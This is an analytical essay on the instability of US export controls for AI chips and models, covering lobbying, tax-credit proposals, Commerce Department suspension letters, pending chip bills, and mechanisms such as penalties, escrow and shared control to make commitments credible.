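Bloomfield and Gordon trace much of the instability in American chip controls to a change in who pays for research. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of research and development in the United States, and businesses paid for 33 percent. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. A company barred from selling to the Soviet bloc still had its biggest customer, the government, and did not want to anger it.

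By 2024 the federal share had fallen to 19 percent and the business share had risen to 75 percent. Federal purchases now make up less than 1 percent of sales at companies such as Micron, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Chinese orders, by contrast, accounted for more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. The share of American exports subject to export controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper.

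Lobbying against controls costs little compared with the sales at stake. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting an earlier chip bill of his (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, so $5 million is less than five hours of those sales. Nvidia therefore has reason to try again after every defeat.

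Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. If companies were confident of the credits, they would have less reason to oppose the controls, and losing a large market would damage their research less.

Bloomfield and Gordon answer two objections. The first is that losing the Chinese market may cost chipmakers little when they can sell everything they produce, as they can now. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but argue that companies decide how much to invest in invention based on the market they expect years ahead. Critics might also call the credits a handout to the world's richest companies, which are owed no compensation for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this argument has some force, but think the government can design credits that raise research spending rather than just profits.

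The answer to the second objection makes the proposal less effective at ending lobbying. Suppose controls cut a chipmaker's annual profit by 10 and lead it to reduce its research budget by 2. A credit of 2 would restore the research but leave shareholders 8 worse off, so the company would still lobby. A credit of 10 would remove the motive to lobby, but 8 of it would be the handout that critics object to. The company would also have to trust Congress not to repeal the credit once the controls were secure.

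Tax credits would not have prevented every reversal. Company lobbying helped bring back the H20 in July 2025, but officials also described its ban as a bargaining chip in trade talks, and a tax credit would not have stopped them from using it that way.

### Rules without a stated purpose

Officials can more easily trade away a security rule when nobody has said exactly what it is for. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American AI controls have this flaw. Officials justified the controls by pointing to biological weapons and cyberattacks, but based the rules on computing power because they can count chips and license shipments. They never settled on a definition of the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent.

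When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Framework, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. It did not have to show that the danger had shrunk, because the framework contained no test of it. Gupta and Reddie think the same gap turned the later decision to sell H200s into a negotiation about revenue and competitiveness. ITIF, a think tank that favours selling more chips to China, has a similar complaint. Its *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that chipmakers had no way to tell whether the reversals of 2025 were meant to win concessions from Beijing, raise money or protect the American lead.

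The remedy is to publish criteria that an official must apply before tightening or loosening a rule. Gupta and Reddie would call an AI system weaponized if somebody deliberately uses it, or already could use it, to do harm or gain a lopsided advantage in a conflict. Harm includes damage to computer systems and people's minds, and giving material help with any of this also counts. They would measure weaponization with regularly updated tests of data and algorithms as well as computing power. An official would then need a test result to relax a rule.

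However, their definition may be too broad to limit officials' discretion, because few useful systems clearly fall outside it. A good general-purpose model can help with propaganda or hacking, and almost any useful system could give an army an advantage. An official could therefore cite the definition to support nearly any restriction.

Good criteria would also cause upheaval before they brought stability. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's army uses AI models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A rule based on military effects might therefore have to cover many cheap devices that the present rules don't cover. The government would lose some bargaining power too. In 2025, when China's licensing rules had stopped some American factories, it helped Washington to be able to offer the H20 in return for magnets.

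### Change by letter

American law lets the Commerce Department change a company's obligations privately and at once. Under the 2018 export control statute, the department can tell a company that an activity needs a licence if the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, it has fairly regularly used letters giving such notice to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress that other agencies did not review the June order against Anthropic's models and that the law did not require them to.

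Six days after that order, members of the House asked whether Commerce would extend the control to other developers through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and considers objections before acting (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators wrote that customers and allies who cannot predict whether they will keep access "will plan around that uncertainty", and asked for the criteria, the responsible officials and the appeal process (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their main evidence that this was already happening was that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. That evidence is weak, because a share price reflects what investors expect, not what customers have done.

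*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (Atlantic Council, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for limiting such orders. Commerce would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and the notice it will give. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after thirty days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. Commerce could restrict a model only on a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models.

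The expiry date would not have shortened the June suspension, which the government lifted after eighteen days. The written finding might have mattered more, because officials presented their evidence verbally and the public accounts of it conflict, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Giving CAISI the decision would be delegation, like letting a central bank set interest rates. But CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, and because it depends on the administration for both, it would struggle to refuse a determined commerce secretary.

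Public notice of a suspension would give hostile users time to exploit the model. Maldonado's proposal avoids this by borrowing a practice from software security. The government would tell the developer about a flaw in confidence, allow it a fixed time to repair the safeguards, and escalate only if the repair failed. Even then, it could restrict one dangerous function before shutting down the whole model. The drawback is that people could go on using a flawed model during the repair. Maldonado would allow faster action against a credible risk of catastrophe, so future disputes would probably be about who decides which risks qualify.

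Both proposals rely on Congress, because a president can cancel a previous president's orders. The Atlantic Council article concedes that a statute cannot stop a later administration from acting differently, but the statute would give courts a standard to enforce. Congress may already have more power over informal changes than officials assumed. In May 2026 the Congressional Record (2026) published a legal decision that a Commerce Department press release counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

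For chips, ITIF would replace much of the discretion with a fixed schedule. American companies could not sell to organisations on official security lists, but other Chinese buyers could order any new chip after a wait of six or twelve months. Nvidia would no longer have to design weaker chips for China, and Chinese buyers would know years ahead what they could get. But the rule would be much more lenient. Under it, Chinese companies could already order the Blackwell chips that Washington has never let them buy. Representative John Moolenaar's draft *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would instead set a rolling annual standard for chip sales. Buyers would know when the limit was due to change, but not necessarily by how much.

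### The chip bills in Congress

By 5 December 2026, Congress was close to writing some chip controls into law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the sponsors needed no further approval because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the leaders had not yet released the final text of this bill.

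| Bill | What it would do | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and give Congress time to block licences for less advanced AI chips | Ban of at least 18 months; 30 days for each review |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Up to a year for Commerce to impose the requirement |
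| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines | 150 days for allies to align their own rules |

(The one-year limit comes from the version a House committee passed in March, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises as too slow.)

Scott opened the hearing with Huang by saying of chip sales to China, "That door must be locked. The key must be thrown away" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But senators had already cut the proposed ban from two years to eighteen months in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. If it became law this month, it could lapse in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office.

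The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly bind the current administration, which already refuses to sell Blackwells to China. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a way to put President Trump's own policy into law. China could buy much the same chips as before, but a president who wanted to offer Blackwells in a trade deal would have to ask Congress first.

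The thirty-day review copies the procedure for arms sales. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales in fifty years and have never stopped a sale this way, since a president can veto the resolution. The procedure works informally, because the State Department consults the committees in private beforehand and usually waits if a senior member objects. Khawam doubts that this cooperation could develop around chips when the administration opposes the review itself.

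The review would also delay only decisions to loosen the rules. Commerce would have to notify Congress before approving a sale, but could still refuse or suspend one by letter the same day. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the department would also have to certify that sales to adversaries do not make American customers wait for chips. In a shortage, that would give officials another ground for refusal. Chinese buyers would therefore have less reason to rely on any licence they received.

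A law meant to end the reversals might itself reverse existing policy. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January, by 42 votes to 2, would have cancelled existing licences for chips such as the H200 and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy.

### Giving customers some recourse

Most of these proposals would give an American company a right to be heard, but a foreign ministry or hospital that lost access would still have no claim against anyone. The simplest remedy is an access guarantee, in which the supplier's government agrees in advance to exempt named institutions in allied countries from emergency orders. Commerce has shown that it can write such a list, since the second June letter restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations. But vetting foreign institutions takes time, and an attacker who broke into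 an exempt institution would keep access despite the emergency order.

A government could still break the guarantee, so customers might ask for compensation as well. Suppose the government agreed to pay the country in the running example a fixed sum in every year of a cut-off. The country would collect the money whether or not it had a substitute, so building one would still bring a net gain of 50p − 15 a year, which is positive when p, the yearly chance of a cut-off, is above 0.3. A fixed payment therefore reduces the motive for independence only if it makes cut-offs less likely.

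Compensation for actual losses works differently. Suppose the government pays half of whatever the country loses. Without a substitute the country loses 80 and receives 40, and with one it loses 30 and receives 15. Building then adds only 25p − 15, so the threshold rises to 0.6. A customer that expects compensation may stay dependent even if it seriously doubts its supply. But it has to believe that the money will arrive, which is difficult when the payer is the government that has just broken its word. A deposit with a neutral holder would solve this but would tie up a large sum for years.

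A customer could more easily get a penalty clause from the developer, since both are used to commercial contracts. The developer cannot overrule its government, but the penalty would give it a strong reason to argue against a suspension. The commercial pressure that makes denial hard to sustain would then help protect access. Developers would probably charge more for such a clause, or refuse it, because they would be insuring customers against a suspension they do not control.

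Some customers will want a copy of the model itself. A developer could place the weights in an allied country under a local operator, so that an order from Washington would not shut the model down. As Maldonado points out, a developer can repair, limit or withdraw a model only where it hosts it. The US government would therefore give up its ability to stop the model there in an emergency, and the developer would have one more site to protect from theft.

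Joint control would keep part of the brake. During the Cold War, American Thor missiles stationed in Britain needed both a British and an American key to launch, so either government could prevent their use. A shared model needs a different arrangement, since the customer wants to stop one government from ending access alone. Suppose three governments each hold a key and any two can keep the model running. If each has a 20 percent chance of withholding its key in a given year, and they decide independently, the model stops with probability

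3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10,

which is half the risk of relying on a single government. In a real emergency the decisions would not be independent, and should not be, because two governments that saw good evidence of danger ought to agree to stop. Washington would have to accept that its allies could outvote it about an American company's product, and nothing in the current bills suggests that it would.

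Owning chips gives a country some protection, but tracking could weaken it. ITIF opposes compulsory location controls partly because friendly countries may fear that an unreliable United States would use the controls against chip owners. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track chips for US government audits, Faisal reports. Tracking software does not itself disable chips, but a foreign owner may struggle to confirm that it could never be used to do so.

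### Making company promises enforceable

California's SB 53 makes voluntary safety policies partly binding. It requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within thirty days. A company facing a pause that would cost it billions could easily pay the fine, or avoid it by changing its framework first.

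A delay like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed would help hold AI rules in place. A company could strengthen its policy at any time, but a change that weakened it would take effect only after, say, ninety days. In August 2026, OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from its first warning about Astra to deciding that its safeguards were adequate, so a ninety-day rule would have kept the old text in force for that whole period. But some rules should change quickly. Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule in 2024 because testing so often was making the tests worse, and a delay would have meant three more months of poor tests. An outside auditor could approve exceptions in such cases.

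Auditors could also check whether a company had met its own standard, which matters more now that companies make some promises conditional on what rivals do. If the same auditor inspected all the leading developers, it could confirm that a rival's safeguards were adequate without revealing how they worked. But a company will tell auditors and officials less if it expects candour to lead to a shutdown. Maldonado warned of this danger after the June order, and the Atlantic Council article recommends that government reviews should not depend on information that developers volunteer.

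### Why a firmer denial can backfire

These devices make promises more credible, but a more credible promise of denial gives its target a stronger reason to build.

Chinese companies responded this way when, in 2007, the United States restricted exports of certain dual-use products that could help China's armed forces. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported similar goods just outside the rule. The affected firms sharply cut their imports of the controlled products, raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patenting by 41 percent, and employed 30 percent more active inventors.

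Unlike the study of Chinese exporters and the annual tariff vote, this one measures spending on alternatives. It shows how firms reacted to a restriction, but does not compare a steady restriction with an erratic one. Patents are a loose measure of independence, since a firm can file many and still make an inferior product. The comparison is also weak evidence about China as a whole if the affected firms hired their inventors from other Chinese companies.

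Bloomfield and Gordon's plan runs into this problem. The government would buy off the companies that lobby for looser controls, which would make the controls stricter and more believable and give China less reason to wait for them to be relaxed. Bloomfield and Gordon acknowledge that Chinese firms turn to other suppliers when controls restrict their supply. Their case depends on subsidised American research advancing faster than Chinese substitutes can catch up, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

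The MATCH Act is a partial answer because it targets the machines China needs to make its own chips. In the running example, a substitute that costs more than 50 a year is not worth having even if denial is certain, so a supplier that can raise the cost above that level may be able to deny access without encouraging independence. But the calculation includes only economic losses, and a government that considers dependence on its chief rival a threat to national security would pay more than 50.

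If a substitute takes three years to build, a country that started when an eighteen-month ban began would finish a year and a half after the ban was due to end. A buyer who believed in the end date would wait for it, so the ban pushes China toward independence only to the extent that Chinese planners expect Congress to renew it. They probably do, after four years in which the limits mostly tightened.

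### Rules that can bend

A promise that nobody can break is dangerous if circumstances change. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a more flexible commitment, in which the government leaves interest rates to an independent central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. It does so only when something serious has happened, and people can rely on the commitment the rest of the time.

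Suppose a government supplies AI models to its allies and sometimes discovers a danger that suspending access would prevent. In one year out of five the danger is minor and would do harm worth 10, and in one year out of twenty it is serious and would do harm worth 200. An ally in the running example buys the cheap open-weight fallback if it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 0.1, and the supplier's leverage then falls from 80 to 40.

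| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a cut-off | Average yearly harm not prevented | Supplier's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government may suspend access at will | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |
| The government may never suspend access | 0 | 12 | 80 |
| The government may suspend access at a cost of 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 80 |

With a penalty of 20, the government ignores the minor dangers and acts on the serious ones. It loses an average of 1 a year to the penalty and accepts 2 a year in minor harm, but its allies stay with it. Complete freedom would prevent that minor harm but halve its leverage. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the decision-makers feeling the penalty themselves. If the harm from a serious danger were 10,000, few would object to a government that suspended access at every alarm.

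The Atlantic Council proposal would create a deterrent of this kind, because officials would have to put their evidence in writing and defend it to Congress within two days. The deterrent would be weak for an administration whose party controls the committees. A treaty's escape clause works on the same principle, but with an agreed penalty instead of political embarrassment.

Bans written into law lack this feature. In 1999, for example, Congress put commercial satellites back under the munitions rules, and that decision stood for more than fifteen years. The AI OVERWATCH Act could create a smaller version of this problem. Under an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), Commerce could not change the technical limits that define a controlled chip until 24 months after it submitted the AI strategy. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, the computing needed for a given level of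 AI performance halves every eight months, so by the end of that period a chip just under the limit could do as much as eight such chips could at the start.

Khawam would therefore prefer to extend the arms-sales review to the most advanced chips as well, with no emergency waiver, instead of banning them. A ban reflects one assessment of the threat and stays in place by inertia after that assessment changes, whereas the arms-sales review has lasted fifty years because it fixes a procedure and leaves the outcome open. Supporters of a ban reply that a review which has never blocked an arms sale is too weak to keep Blackwells out of China. A review would also leave foreign buyers guessing about each decision, though they would know who would decide and roughly when.
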